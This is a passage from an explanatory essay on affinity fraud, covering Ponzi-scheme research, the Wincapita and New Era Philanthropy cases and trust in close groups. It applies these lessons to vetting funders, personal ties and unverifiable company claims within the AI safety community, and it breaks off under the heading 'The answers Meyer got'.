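# How high-trust communities fail to vet leaders, and what that means for AI safety

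## Trust, vetting and affinity fraud

Affinity fraud is fraud against members of an identifiable group, such as a church, an immigrant community, an army unit or a profession, by someone who belongs to the group or pretends to. Regulators use the term mainly for investment scams, but the weakness behind those scams is much more common. People who share a background or a cause tend to check one another less than they would check a stranger. Vetting means checking a person's record and claims before giving them trust, money or power. Close communities sometimes skip it for the people who matter most, their leaders and donors.

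AI safety is one such community, made up of the researchers, funders, nonprofits, online forums and company staff who work to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. One of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to be stealing from the customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. Its members also have to decide how much to believe the companies that build the most capable AI systems, where many of their friends and former colleagues work. Most of those decisions don't involve fraud, but they depend on the same habits of trust.

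### How affinity fraud works

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, has published several warnings about affinity fraud. Its glossary entry *Affinity fraud* defines the term as investment scams that prey on members of identifiable groups, such as religious and ethnic communities, the elderly and professional groups. The SEC's longer *Investor Bulletin* adds that the investment is almost always either fake, or real but misrepresented by the promoter, who may lie about the risk of loss, the track record or his own past.

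Fraudsters often enter a community through a respected member. They convince a minister or a successful businessman, for example, that the investment is sound, and that person recommends it to everyone else. According to the SEC, such leaders may not realise that the investment is a scam, and may lose their own money in it. A member can therefore be right that the minister wouldn't lie to them and still be defrauded. The SEC advises people to research the promoter and the investment however trustworthy the person who brings the offer seems, and never to invest solely on a fellow member's recommendation.

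The group ties that help a fraudster raise money also delay the fraud's discovery. Victims often try to work things out within the group instead of notifying the authorities or going to court, particularly when respected leaders persuaded them to invest. Regulators therefore have little information, and the next person to hear the sales pitch gets no warning.

The groups vary widely. The SEC pursued a Miami property developer who raised $135 million from more than 400 people, mainly Cuban exiles, and pledged the same real estate as collateral to several of them. In another case, a company raised almost $6 million from nearly 80 evangelical Christians. In a third, a promoter took in nearly $11 million, often over meals in expensive restaurants around Fort Lauderdale, from clients who came to him through friends and relatives. Many of these clients belonged to the gay community of one Florida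 town.

Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the organiser pays existing investors with money from new ones and calls the payments profit. Since the scheme earns little or nothing, it needs a constant flow of new money, and it tends to collapse when recruits run short or many investors ask for their money back at once. A tight community suits this kind of fraud because satisfied members recruit others. Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire (2015) found in *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* that schemes tend to be more successful for the people who run them when fraudster and victims are linked in this way.

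### Where trust comes from

In 1986 the sociologist Lynne Zucker divided trust in economic life by its source, and researchers on fraud still use her scheme. Nash, Bouchard and Malm (2017), in *Twisting trust*, applied it to the victims of Eron Mortgage, a Canadian company that ran a Ponzi scheme in the 1990s. They describe her three sources as follows:

- **Past dealings** (Zucker's "process-based" trust). People trust someone because of earlier exchanges, or because of that person's expertise, status or reputation.
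- **Shared characteristics.** People trust someone who resembles them in religion, ethnicity, family background or profession.
- **Institutions.** People trust regulators, auditors, licences and other formal arrangements that exist to keep a market honest. Zucker thought that people come to rely on these so heavily that the institutions end up as a substitute for trust.

One fraudster can draw on several sources of trust. ESSEC Knowledge's *What leads us to trust untrustworthy investment opportunities?* summarises interviews with people who lost money to the New York financier Bernard Madoff. Some cited a rich friend's recommendation, some his standing in Jewish philanthropy, and some his claim that the SEC had looked into him and found nothing wrong.

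There is some evidence that people rank past dealings above the other sources of trust. Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, including Zucker, surveyed 392 relationships between buying and selling firms in *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (2017). Past dealings were the more effective way of building trust when uncertainty was high, and shared characteristics worked relatively better when it was low. Uncertainty made no significant difference to the effect of institutions. But the study examined how trust arises between firms and did not test whether the trusted firm deserved it. A Ponzi scheme, for example, pays its early investors promptly, so their past dealings with the organiser are excellent until the payments stop.

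### Why personal ties help, and why they hurt

The classic account of this problem is by another sociologist, Mark Granovetter. In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), he asked why people in business do not cheat one another more often. Some economists answered that clever contracts and institutions make cheating too expensive, while others appealed to a general morality that most people absorb. Granovetter found both answers inadequate. He argued that contracts replace trust without producing it, and give clever people a reason to look for ways around them. He thought general morality might explain why a traveller tips in a restaurant he will never visit again, but doubted that it would hold up if the sums were large.

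His own answer was that people rely on particular relationships. A general reputation for honesty helps, but word from a trusted friend who has dealt with the person is better, and one's own past dealings with them are best. Information from one's own dealings is easy to get, detailed and known to be accurate. The other party also wants the business to continue, and over time the relationship creates social expectations that make cheating harder. Diamond merchants can seal a deal with a handshake because their close community watches its members and quickly spreads news of bad behaviour.

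Granovetter then argued that personal relations may be necessary for trust but do not guarantee honest behaviour, and can make possible a larger abuse than strangers could manage. He wrote, "The more complete the trust, the greater the potential gain from malfeasance." An embezzler, for example, has to win trust before anyone lets him near the accounts. Large frauds also need a team whose members trust each other to keep quiet. The shape of the network matters too, since people who can call on many allies can do more damage than isolated individuals.

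His example comes from the same diamond trade. The owner of a diamond company was defrauding a finance firm with invoices for fake sales, and he needed his accounting staff's help. When one of them began cooperating with investigators, he hired someone to murder her and her assistant. Three television technicians who came to their aid also died.

Granovetter thought such cases were infrequent, and took their rarity as a sign of how strong personal relations are. His essay is a theoretical argument with illustrations, so it cannot establish how often trust goes wrong, but it helps explain how a community can feel well informed when it is not. When ten friends vouch for a man but nine of them heard about him from the tenth, the group has one piece of evidence that looks like ten, and possibly nobody in the group can tell.

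### What trust saves

Communities still need some trust, because checking takes time and money, and a group that checked everything would get little done. *Determinants of generalized trust* cites research that links higher trust to lower costs of making and monitoring deals. It also links trust to economic growth, though researchers still dispute the direction of cause and effect there.

Research on the trade in Pokémon cards shows more exactly when trust can safely replace checking. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) analysed 960,029 eBay listings. A card's price depends on its condition, which a buyer cannot verify from the listing. Sellers can pay an independent company to grade the card, describe its condition themselves for free, or make no claim. They paid for grading in 4% of listings and graded the card themselves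 in 33%.

The two researchers explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose a good card is worth V and a bad one nothing, and buyers think a share π₀ of cards are good. The owner of a bad card who makes no claim gets π₀V. If he calls it good and buyers believe him, he gets V, but the buyer then leaves bad feedback, which costs him φρ in later sales. Here ρ is his reputation, from 0 to 1, and φ measures how much damage to it hurts. Lying does not pay as long as V − φρ is less than π₀V, which rearranges to:

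V < φρ / (1 − π₀)

With the paper's baseline values (φ = 0.5, π₀ = 0.3), a seller with a perfect reputation has no reason to lie about a card worth less than about 0.71 in the model's units. For a seller with half that reputation, the limit is about 0.36. Reputation works like a deposit that the seller forfeits if he lies, so it deters lies only up to a certain size. Well above the limit, honest sellers do better to pay for outside grading, whose credibility doesn't depend on who the seller is.

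The listings mostly fit the model. Outside grading was more common for expensive cards, and sellers with better reputations relied more on their own word. But among cards with outside grades, a better reputation went with a lower price relative to the market, although the model predicts no effect.

The formula assumes that the buyer eventually opens the envelope and sees the card, and this assumption matters more outside the card trade. If nobody ever finds out whether the claim was true, the seller loses nothing by lying, φ is in effect zero, and even a perfect reputation doesn't guarantee honesty. A long delay has a similar effect, because a fraudster can collect money for years before anybody learns the truth.

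It matters whether a check is independent, meaning that it tests a claim with evidence the person making the claim does not control. Some of Eron's investors did investigate the company, but Nash and colleagues describe its falsified documents as almost impossible to detect and think the documents gave investors a false sense of security.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is small enough for much of its trust to rest on personal relations. Roughly 1,100 people worked in it full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and whose members came to see advanced AI as one of the world's most important problems. It also overlaps with the rationalists, who gather around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 and where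 much of the early argument about dangerous AI took place. Many people who publish on AI safety, especially in universities, belong to neither group, and their share of the research is growing. But people in the core of the field share friends, forums and a vocabulary, so they have plenty of what Zucker called characteristic-based trust.

AI safety also has few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main ones, with figures that are often best guesses; Manifund is itself a funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million in 2025, more than twice the combined total of the other listed funders with figures for that year. Most of its money comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some of the smaller funders share backers. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, together financed the 2026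 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose evaluators include Yudkowsky and several other well-known forum writers. An applicant who has lost the confidence of a few people may therefore be turned down by several funders. Critics may face the same problem, and fear of it may discourage others from speaking up.

People also move between the nonprofits and the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to found a nonprofit that does alignment research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience team at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, up from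 nothing in 2025, which would make it the second-largest funder on the list.

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 will probably strengthen these links. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, a hostile commentary by Shultz (2026), points out that many of the newly rich employees are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. If they fund AI safety work, some of the people whose job is to judge Anthropic will have a conflict of interest, because they will depend on donors whose wealth rises with its share price.

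Critics think effective altruism's close ties have already compromised it. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Both are opinion pieces, and close ties are not in themselves evidence of bad judgment. People who have worked at a lab know things about it that outsiders do not, and a new field has to draw on the people who care about it. Some funders have also taken precautions. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, so that its policy funding stays independent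 of those companies' success.

### Fraud, broken promises and claims nobody can check

Arguments about trust in AI safety often run together accusations that need very different evidence.

Fraud is deliberate deception about a matter of fact to gain something from the person deceived. A promoter commits fraud if she tells an investor that his money is in real estate when she has spent it on a car. Bank records and internal messages can prove the deception, and courts have procedures for weighing such evidence. An accusation of fraud is a disputed allegation until a court or regulator has made a finding or the accused has admitted it.

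People sometimes break promises they made sincerely, because money runs out, a competitor moves faster, or the promise turns out to have been a bad idea. To judge a broken promise, someone needs the text of the promise, the text of whatever replaced it, and a record of what the promiser did in between. It also matters whether the promiser announced the change or other people discovered it. American law can treat a promise as fraud if the person who made it never meant to keep it, but that requires evidence of their intentions at the time, which a later change of course does not provide. Even without fraud, a broken promise can be serious, and a good reason to give less weight to the next one.

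A claim that outsiders can't check may still be true. Suppose a company reports that an unreleased model passed its internal safety tests, and only the company has access to the model, the tests and the results. Outsiders have no grounds for calling the report false or accusing the company of lying. They also have little reason to believe it beyond the company's reputation, which is weak evidence for a claim that no outsider will ever test. The remedy is an independent check.

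An organisation can also move from one of these conditions to another. A court in British Columbia found that Eron was a fraud from the start. Nash and colleagues contrast it with Fountain Oil and Gas, which began as a legitimate business and turned to fraud later. Even an investor who vetted Fountain carefully in its early days could not have found the fraud, because it had not yet begun.

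## What studies of Ponzi schemes show about trust within groups

The SEC's examples show that affinity fraud happens, but not how common it is, or how much a fraudster gains from sharing a church or a homeland with his victims. A few researchers have tried to measure this. They have fairly good evidence that personal ties help a fraud spread and last, but much weaker evidence that trusting or religious communities suffer more fraud than others.

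### American court records

Deason and colleagues searched the SEC's website for cases that mentioned a Ponzi or pyramid scheme and, after merging duplicates, found 376 schemes that the agency prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. Most were far smaller than the famous ones. The median scheme took in $14.7 million from 150 investors and ran for about three years before the SEC went to court. In 17% of cases, the main perpetrator already had a conviction for financial fraud, which investors could have found by searching court records.

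The researchers also recorded how the SEC described the victims. It mentioned elderly victims in 17% of the schemes, the fraudster's family or friends in 11%, people who shared his religion in 10%, people who shared his ethnic background in 7%, and clients of his legitimate business in 1%. The researchers report that 46% of schemes involved an affinity link or elderly victims, but that figure is probably too high. It equals the sum of the separate categories, which counts some schemes more than once because about 10% fell into two or more categories. Without the double counting, the share is no more than about 36%. The researchers may also have missed some affinity links, because they recorded only those mentioned in the SEC's documents.

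They then looked for features that went with longer or larger schemes, comparing schemes that were alike in the other respects they had measured. They worked with logarithms, which turn into percentages easily. The coefficient for paid recruiters was 0.475, for example, and e^0.475 is about 1.61, so schemes that paid people to bring in investors raised about 61% more money. Converted in the same way, the main results are:

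| Feature of the scheme | How long it lasted | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Each type of affinity link | 20% longer | No clear difference |
| Elderly victims | 35% longer | No clear difference |
| Paid recruiters | No clear difference | 61% more |
| Advertising in mass media or online | 40% shorter | No clear difference |
| Fraudster with a previous conviction | 27% shorter | No clear difference |

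So the claim that affinity schemes are more successful holds only for how long they lasted, not for the money raised or the fraudster's cut. Lasting 20% longer adds about seven months to a typical three-year scheme. The longer duration fits the SEC's account of victims who try to settle things within the group before they call the authorities, though the data cannot show that this is the reason.

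The models also explain only about 13% of the variation in how long schemes lasted and less than 2% of the variation in how much money they raised. Paid recruiters were the only feature that predicted a scheme's size, and they predicted little of it. The cause could also run the other way, since a scheme that is already growing fast can afford to pay recruiters.

Deason and colleagues expected more schemes in states where more people tell pollsters that strangers can be trusted. They found a tendency in that direction, with a p-value of 0.13. If trust made no difference, chance would still produce a link this strong about one time in eight, and researchers usually want one in twenty or better. The link met that standard in one of four further versions of the model. Having an SEC office in the state was a far better predictor. Other things equal, states with one had more than four times as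 many cases, which suggests that the count partly reflects where the SEC looks. Utah, where many people belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had the second-highest rate after Washington, DC, and the researchers connect this to affinity fraud. Nationally, however, states with more religious people had fewer schemes than other states of similar population in their main model.

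The sample of 376 schemes includes only those the SEC took to court, so even the result on duration is uncertain. If church members who discover a fraud early often settle it privately, mostly longer frauds would reach the SEC, and affinity schemes would look more durable than they are. If loyal groups hide even long frauds, affinity schemes would seem to collapse sooner than they do.

Many of these schemes seem to have come to light because markets fell. The SEC brought more cases in quarters when share prices dropped, and the most in the last quarter of 2009, after the financial crisis. Deason and colleagues suggest that investors wanted their money back in bad times and that regulators had bigger budgets after a crash. When withdrawals came before regulators acted, the fraud ended because the money ran out, not because anyone had checked the promoter's claims.

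### Wincapita: a fraud that spread by invitation

Court records contain little about who persuaded whom to invest. The best evidence on this comes from Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008. The economist Ville Rantala collected data by hand from 53,000 pages of police documents, including interviews with 3,323 investors whose investments he could identify. He published the main results in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (2019). A 2016 draft of that paper and a companion study, *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (2017), contain much more detail.

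Hannu Kailajärvi, a programmer with no background in finance, ran Wincapita almost alone. He claimed at first to make money by betting on horse races, and from 2005 by trading euros against dollars, but he made no investments. More than 10,000 people, about one Finn in 500, paid in over €104 million and withdrew €89 million of it. When Kailajärvi fled in March 2008, he took down the website and destroyed the records. Swedish police arrested him nine months later, and a Finnish court convicted him of aggravated fraud.

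To join Wincapita, a newcomer needed an invitation from a member who knew him personally, and the rules banned members from advertising the scheme in public. Inviters earned €200 for each new member, plus 20% of any profit that appeared in the new member's account. Wincapita kept another 10%, leaving the investor with 70%. Inviters earned nothing from people their recruits brought in. These sums were only numbers on a website until somebody withdrew them, and members had to leave their money in for six months.

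An inviter therefore had a conflict of interest, because he gained when his friend invested more. But inviters seem to have believed what they told their friends. The median inviter put 31% of a year's income into Wincapita, compared with 20% for the median member who invited nobody. After Rantala allowed for income, age, sex, education and the year of joining, inviters still invested more, by 13 to 14% of a year's income. Enthusiasm probably explains much of this, since people who are excited about an investment put more into it and talk about it more. Asking whether a friend had put his own money in would not have exposed the fraud, because he usually had.

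Many inviters also had good reasons for their confidence. Among the pairs whose joining dates Rantala could compare, the median new member joined seven months after his inviter, a month after the inviter could first withdraw money. Members reported returns of several hundred percent over six months. So a newcomer could hear that the profits were real from someone he trusted, who may have had the cash in his bank account. Only trading records could have shown where the money came from, and Wincapita kept no books.

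Rantala also found that people invested more when their inviter was richer, older or better educated than they were. Those with a richer inviter invested an extra 6 to 12% of a year's income, which is a lot given that the median member invested 23%. Those with an older inviter invested an extra 5 to 8%, and those with a better educated inviter an extra 6% or so. Those whose inviter was less educated than they were invested 13% less. One explanation is that richer, older or better educated people seem more credible. Rantala also suggests envy, or at least the wish to keep up, because the effect of income was strongest when the inviter earned only slightly more than the newcomer.

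The claim that respectable endorsers draw in more money is plausible, and the Wincapita data support it, but less firmly than these percentages suggest. To remove the effect of an inviter's general persuasiveness, Rantala compared people who had the same inviter. Within such a group, the income gap between inviter and newcomer varies only with the newcomer's income, and a poorer newcomer who invests the same €8,000 has invested a larger share of his income. Rantala's main models adjust for income, which should remove most of the problem, but the result depends on how well the adjustment works. The inviter's income alone did not predict how much people invested.

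A small number of members did most of the recruiting. Only a quarter invited anyone, and half of those invited no more than two people, while one member brought in 120. Rantala simulated a network with the same number of members, share of inviters and average number of recruits per inviter, but without the few very prolific recruiters. The real network reached every member through chains of at most 15 invitations from Kailajärvi, while the simulated one needed chains of up to 161 on average. In a simple model, the real network could also support payouts to investors about five times as large as the simulated one could before the scheme ran out of money.

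The most active recruiters tended to be well-connected men with high incomes. Rantala mentions sales representatives, corporate managers and people active in religious communities, as well as several entrepreneurs or executives who recruited many of their own employees. If a few of these people had asked for audited accounts, they would probably have slowed Wincapita more than hundreds of ordinary members making the same request.

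### Why a public warning did not stop it

In September 2007 an investigative journalist suggested on Finnish television that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. According to Rantala, this was its first public coverage. Many investors later told the police that the programme had strengthened their faith in Wincapita. Because it kept operating and the authorities took no visible action, these investors concluded that the authorities must have looked into it and found it legitimate.

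The Finnish financial regulator had decided that autumn that, on the information available, Wincapita did not fall under its supervision. Currency trading was lightly regulated. The shell company was in Panama, the bank account in Britain and the website on a server in Luxembourg, and the authorities could not get access to any of them without clear evidence of a crime. Nobody had complained, because nobody had lost money yet. The regulator had not examined Wincapita, but members took its silence to mean that it had and was satisfied.

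People kept joining after the broadcast. Of the investors in Rantala's sample, 43% joined during 2007 and 26% in 2008, when the scheme had about two months left. The sample probably overstates the share of late joiners, because nobody who joined in 2008 could have withdrawn anything before the collapse. All of them lost money and so had a reason to contact the police, and 57% of those interviewed had come forward themselves. Even so, hundreds of people joined the scheme months after a journalist had publicly questioned it. The police files don't record how many of them had heard about the programme, or how many others heard about it and stayed away.

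Wincapita's members were not especially naive. They earned more than typical Finns, and 38% had a degree, compared with 28% of adults. Rantala suggests that instead of answering the hard question of whether to trust the scheme, some of them answered the easier question of whether to trust the person who told them about it. He did not test this idea directly, but it fits the way they joined.

Wincapita is better evidence about personal ties than about shared identity. Members recruited relatives, neighbours, colleagues, business partners and people they knew from hobbies or church, and the scheme spread to nearly every region of Finland without depending on one religion or ethnic group. The police had no list of the people who had turned down an invitation, so the data cannot show what those people noticed or whom they asked.

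### Religion and the choice of investor

Religious groups appear often in stories of affinity fraud, and there is some reason to expect religious people to be easier to defraud. Baptist News Global reports that the political scientists Robert Putnam and David Campbell found in a large American survey that religious people are more trusting, and that both religious and non-religious Americans see them as more trustworthy. A fraudster who joins a church would benefit from both. But Baptist News Global also reports that the SEC had not examined whether religious groups are more susceptible to fraud.

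*Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* (Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, 2024) reports the most direct test. It asked 1,030 Americans which of two imaginary men they would choose to invest their money. Andrew is a respected member of your church and a friend of your friends, and other members are investing with him. You know nothing about his education. He says his software trades commodity futures and will earn 50 to 300% a year. Jim is a stockbroker with a finance degree whom you don't know personally, and he expects to earn about 6% a year. Andrew got 36% of the choices.

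People who were more religious chose Andrew more often. Each extra point on a 21-point scale of religiosity raised the odds of choosing him by 4%. Someone well above average in religiosity (by one standard deviation) would choose him about 42% of the time, compared with 36% for an average respondent. The difference is modest, and religiosity, trust and belief in a just world together explained only about 1% of the variation in people's choices.

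Dearden and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between trust and choosing Andrew (p = 0.24 in the full model), although their abstract says that trust also went with choosing him, to a lesser extent. Older people were less likely to choose him, even though the SEC mentions the elderly more often than any other group of victims in Ponzi cases.

The design makes even the result on religion hard to interpret, because Andrew and Jim differ in almost every way. Someone who picked Andrew may have trusted a fellow churchgoer, or may have wanted the 300% return. Respondents without a church had to imagine belonging to one, and may have found Andrew's standing there less impressive for that reason alone. The respondents also had no money at stake. A better experiment would keep the investment, its return and the seller's qualifications the same, and change only whether the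 seller belongs to the respondent's church.

### Asking friends about a company that turns bad

Members of a close group have an advantage over strangers because they can ask around. Fountain Oil and Gas, a company that began honestly and later turned to fraud, is a good case for testing whether careful investors can avoid the worst losses by asking their friends. Baker and Faulkner (2003), in *Diffusion of Fraud*, used company archives, interviews and a survey to study how investment in its wells spread, and compared personal networks with impersonal methods of selling.

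The paper's main point is that the things that made Fountain successful as a legitimate business also made its later fraud successful, which is awkward for anyone who relies on a track record. The paper also considers how the method of selling affected investors' losses, but the abstract does not state that checking through friends protected anyone.

Such a claim would be hard to establish from Fountain in any case. If investors who had asked friends about the company lost less than the others, their friends might have given them good warnings. Or well-connected people might have heard about Fountain earlier, while it was still drilling honestly, and made money for that reason. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who invested at the same time and know what their friends told them.

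### The missing comparison

A fraud can clearly spread to thousands of people through personal ties. But most of these data cannot show whether close communities suffer more fraud than loose ones, because they include only people who invested in a fraud.

About one scheme in ten in the American sample involved a religious tie, while about half of Americans belonged to a religious body in 2000, by the figures Deason and colleagues use. This does not show that religious people are safer, since most frauds against them have nothing to do with their church. To judge whether one in ten is a lot, one would need to know what share of honest private investments are sold through churches. If that share were also a tenth, fraudsters would be using churches no more than honest sellers do.

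Some research does have a comparison group. Deason and colleagues cite a 1995 nationwide survey by Titus and colleagues that covered attempted frauds as well as completed ones. An attempt was more likely to succeed when the target knew the fraudster or knew of him.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study by Christopher Yenkey that comes closer still to a fair test. A Kenyan stockbroker, Nyaga, had clients from almost all of the country's tribes and cheated some of them. Yenkey compared the client list with the claims investors had registered with Kenya's compensation fund. Clients from the broker's own tribe were more likely to be victims than his other clients. The risk was higher still for members of his tribe who lived where people could be attacked because of their tribe, and so had most reason to stick with their own.

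This evidence comes from one broker in one country. The claims would not include clients who stayed silent out of loyalty, so the real gap could be larger. But all the clients had chosen the same broker, which removes the biggest weakness of the other studies. He more often cheated the clients who shared his identity, even though they had chosen him partly for protection.

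## New Era Philanthropy: charities that trusted a funder

The Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, a charity near Philadelphia, promised between 1989 and 1995 to double any money that donors and other charities left with it for a few months. More than 180 evangelical groups, colleges and seminaries became involved, along with universities, museums and some very rich people. Wincapita's investors were private individuals, few of whom could have examined that scheme properly, but the organisations that left money with New Era had accountants, lawyers and boards of directors. New Era's founder, John G. Bennett Jr., went to prison for what a federal appeals court called the largest charity fraud in history.

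### A plan to cover overdrafts

Bennett had run drug-abuse programmes and then advised charities on raising money. According to the Third Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Bennett* (1998), his businesses were in trouble by 1989 and he began kiting cheques, writing them between his own accounts so that each account seemed to hold money that did not exist. To cover the overdrafts, he invited friends to join a new giving programme. He told them that if they left a gift with New Era for a few months, a wealthy anonymous donor would match it and New Era would pass the doubled sum to a charity of their choice, but he had invented the donor.

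The first payments fell due in January 1990. Christianity Today's *Fraud* (1997) reports that Bennett made them with a $250,000 cheque that the telephone company Bell Atlantic had sent to his consulting firm. After that New Era was a Ponzi scheme. From about 1993 he also let charities deposit their own funds, often from their endowments. Smith (2020), in *25 Years Ago*, points out that the original idea then no longer made sense. A matching gift encourages people to give, but a charity that moves its own savings to New Era has raised nothing new, and it is hard to see why a philanthropist would match those savings.

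Public county records showed six federal tax liens against Bennett or his consulting business between 1981 and 1983, and another for $29,250 in 1984. Compassion International had hired Bennett as a fundraiser in 1979, and its then president, Wally Erickson, caught him sending in false reports of success. Compassion therefore stayed out of New Era, but Erickson did not warn anyone else. In Christianity Today's *The ‘Post-New Era’ Era*, he said that Bennett had spoken of a spiritual conversion and might have changed, and that "There is a thin line between slander and fair warning." Their shared faith gave Erickson a reason to believe Bennett had repented, and the other charities never heard about the false reports.

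### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a scheme collects deposits of D, spends them, and promises to double them in six months. It then needs 2D from new depositors to pay the first ones, and will owe the new depositors 4D six months later. After n half-years, the payment due is:

2ⁿ × D

If D is $1 million, the scheme needs $4 million at the end of the first year, $64 million at the end of the third and $1,024 million at the end of the fifth.

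Very little of this money stays with the organiser. Suppose the scheme collapses just after paying out that $1,024 million. The last depositors have lost $1,024 million, the earlier ones have gained $1,023 million between them, and the organiser has spent the $1 million he started with. On paper he owes the last depositors $2,048 million, because he promised to double their money. So the debts in a doubling scheme greatly exceed the real losses, and most of the missing money has gone to earlier participants.

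Bennett could slow the growth of the debt by making people wait longer. Doubling every three months multiplies a debt by 16 in a year, doubling every six months by 4, and doubling every ten months by about 2.3. New Era's holding period began at three months and later rose to six, nine or ten, depending on the fund. In spring 1995 Bennett offered some participants two and a half times their money after nine months. The payout was larger than doubling in six months, but the debt grew more slowly, by a factor of about 3.4 a year, and Bennett had three more months before he had to pay.

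For a surprisingly long time, New Era's income grew almost as fast as a debt that doubles every six months. It received $41.3 million in 1993 and $122 million in the first four months of 1995, so its average monthly intake rose about ninefold. Such a debt would grow about tenfold over the 20 months between the midpoints of those periods. Bennett borrowed to fill the gap, using the charities' deposits as security. His month-end debt to the stockbroker Prudential Securities rose from under $1 million in January 1995 to $48.8 million in April, according to a disciplinary order (SEC, 2001).

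### Why institutions joined

To join New Era, an organisation needed a nomination from one of Bennett's inner circle of donors, which made membership feel like an honour. Paul Nelson, president of the Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability (ECFA), which accredits evangelical charities, told The NonProfit Times in 2005 that people waited for an invitation, and that the question then became how much New Era would accept. He also said that board members and chief executives brought the idea to their organisations. By the time the accountants, who might have objected, heard about New Era, their superiors had therefore often already decided to take part.

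The payments were also real. In Christianity Today's *Ministry Funds Lost in New Era Bankruptcy*, the financial consultant Barry Gardner recalled, "All your other friends were bragging about their checks." As with Wincapita, the checks showed that the scheme could pay, but not where the money came from.

Bennett also gained credibility from his links with John Whitehead, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, William Simon, a former US Treasury secretary, and above all the investor Sir John Templeton, who made him a director or trustee of several mutual funds in 1990. Simon recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Era Founder Took Comfort-and Cash-From Former Treasury Secretary* (1998) that he praised Bennett to others and was impressed that people like Templeton backed him. A charity that counted both men's support as evidence was therefore partly counting Templeton twice. Simon put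 in more than $3 million shortly before the collapse and lost it. He had also asked to become one of the anonymous donors, but Bennett put him off, though a real matching programme would have had good reason to accept.

Some people who recommended New Era gained from doing so. From 1992 Bennett encouraged intermediaries to collect money from smaller contributors. In return, they could direct a share of the doubled funds to a favourite charity as a "thank offering", according to the second part of Christianity Today's *Fraud*. Bennett denied knowing of this or approving it. Smith describes a sales force on 10% commission. One adviser to other nonprofits earned $162,500 from New Era in 1993 as a consultant. He had a conflict of interest, but he probably believed in New Era, because his own charity had money in it when it failed.

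New Era warned in its literature that it would exclude organisations that asked questions the literature didn't cover. Hans Finzel, who ran the Colorado ministry WorldVenture, told Smith that when his organisation asked who the donors were, it learned that investigating would stop the money. The rule was effective because only the organisation that asked would lose funding, while everybody would benefit from any warning it produced.

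### Checks that Bennett controlled

Charities that deposited at least $400,000 with New Era could check on their money by telephoning Prudential's office in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and giving a code. The office would confirm that New Era had bought a US Treasury bill on their behalf. At least a dozen charities called. The SEC found that Bennett had told the office it could reveal only the agent's name, the type of investment, its maturity date and the fact that the money was with Prudential. The office did not tell callers that the bills were held in New Era's own account as security for its loan. Because Bennett had limited what the office could say, its answers misled callers even though they were accurate. Prudential and two of its employees accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

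When an auditor from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) visited in 1994, Bennett hid the matching programme and handed over minutes of board meetings that he had dictated the day before. New Era received a favourable letter, which he showed to doubters as reassurance, although the IRS had never examined the part of New Era they were worried about.

### Albert Meyer's check

Albert Meyer taught accounting at Spring Arbor College, a small Christian college in Michigan, and earned extra money in its business office. Smith and The NonProfit Times describe how he worked out what New Era was:

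1. **He noticed an odd payment.** While reconciling the college's bank statements, Meyer found a $296,000 transfer to the "Heritage of Value Foundation". He could not find it in the library's directory of foundations. The directory's editor told him it was another name for New Era.
2. **He tested the explanation.** His boss said that New Era kept the money in safe government bonds and lived on the interest. At 5% a year, $296,000 earns less than $4,000 in ninety days. New Era would have needed hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank to pay its costs that way, but it claimed to return deposits within months. Meyer also asked why the college could not keep the money in escrow, meaning with an independent third party.
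3. **He obtained the tax returns.** American charities file an annual return, Form 990, which the public can ask to see. The IRS sent Meyer New Era's after several attempts. New Era had received about $40 million and paid out $38 million, which left far too little if each deposit really stayed for six months.
4. **He estimated the interest.** By his calculation, $20 million from charities should have produced at least $500,000. New Era's 1993 return showed $33,788 in interest, on contributions of $41.3 million.
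5. **He looked for the debts.** Money that a charity expects back is a liability of whoever holds it. New Era's balance sheet should have shown millions of dollars in such liabilities, and it showed none.

Meyer's 5% interest rate was high, since short-term Treasury bills paid closer to 3% in 1993. But even at 3%, $41.3 million held for six months would earn about $620,000, or 18 times what New Era reported. The low interest could have been innocent if most of the deposits had arrived in December, but then New Era would still have held them at the end of the year. Its balance sheet would have listed them as money owed, and it did not.

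Meyer did not need to find out whether the anonymous donors existed, because either way the deposits were not where Bennett said they were. His evidence was only partly independent, since New Era prepared its own tax returns. But Bennett could not easily make the returns consistent with his promises, because reporting the liabilities would have revealed the matching programme to the IRS. Nobody could have made this check in the early years, because New Era filed no returns until February 1993.

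### The answers Meyer got

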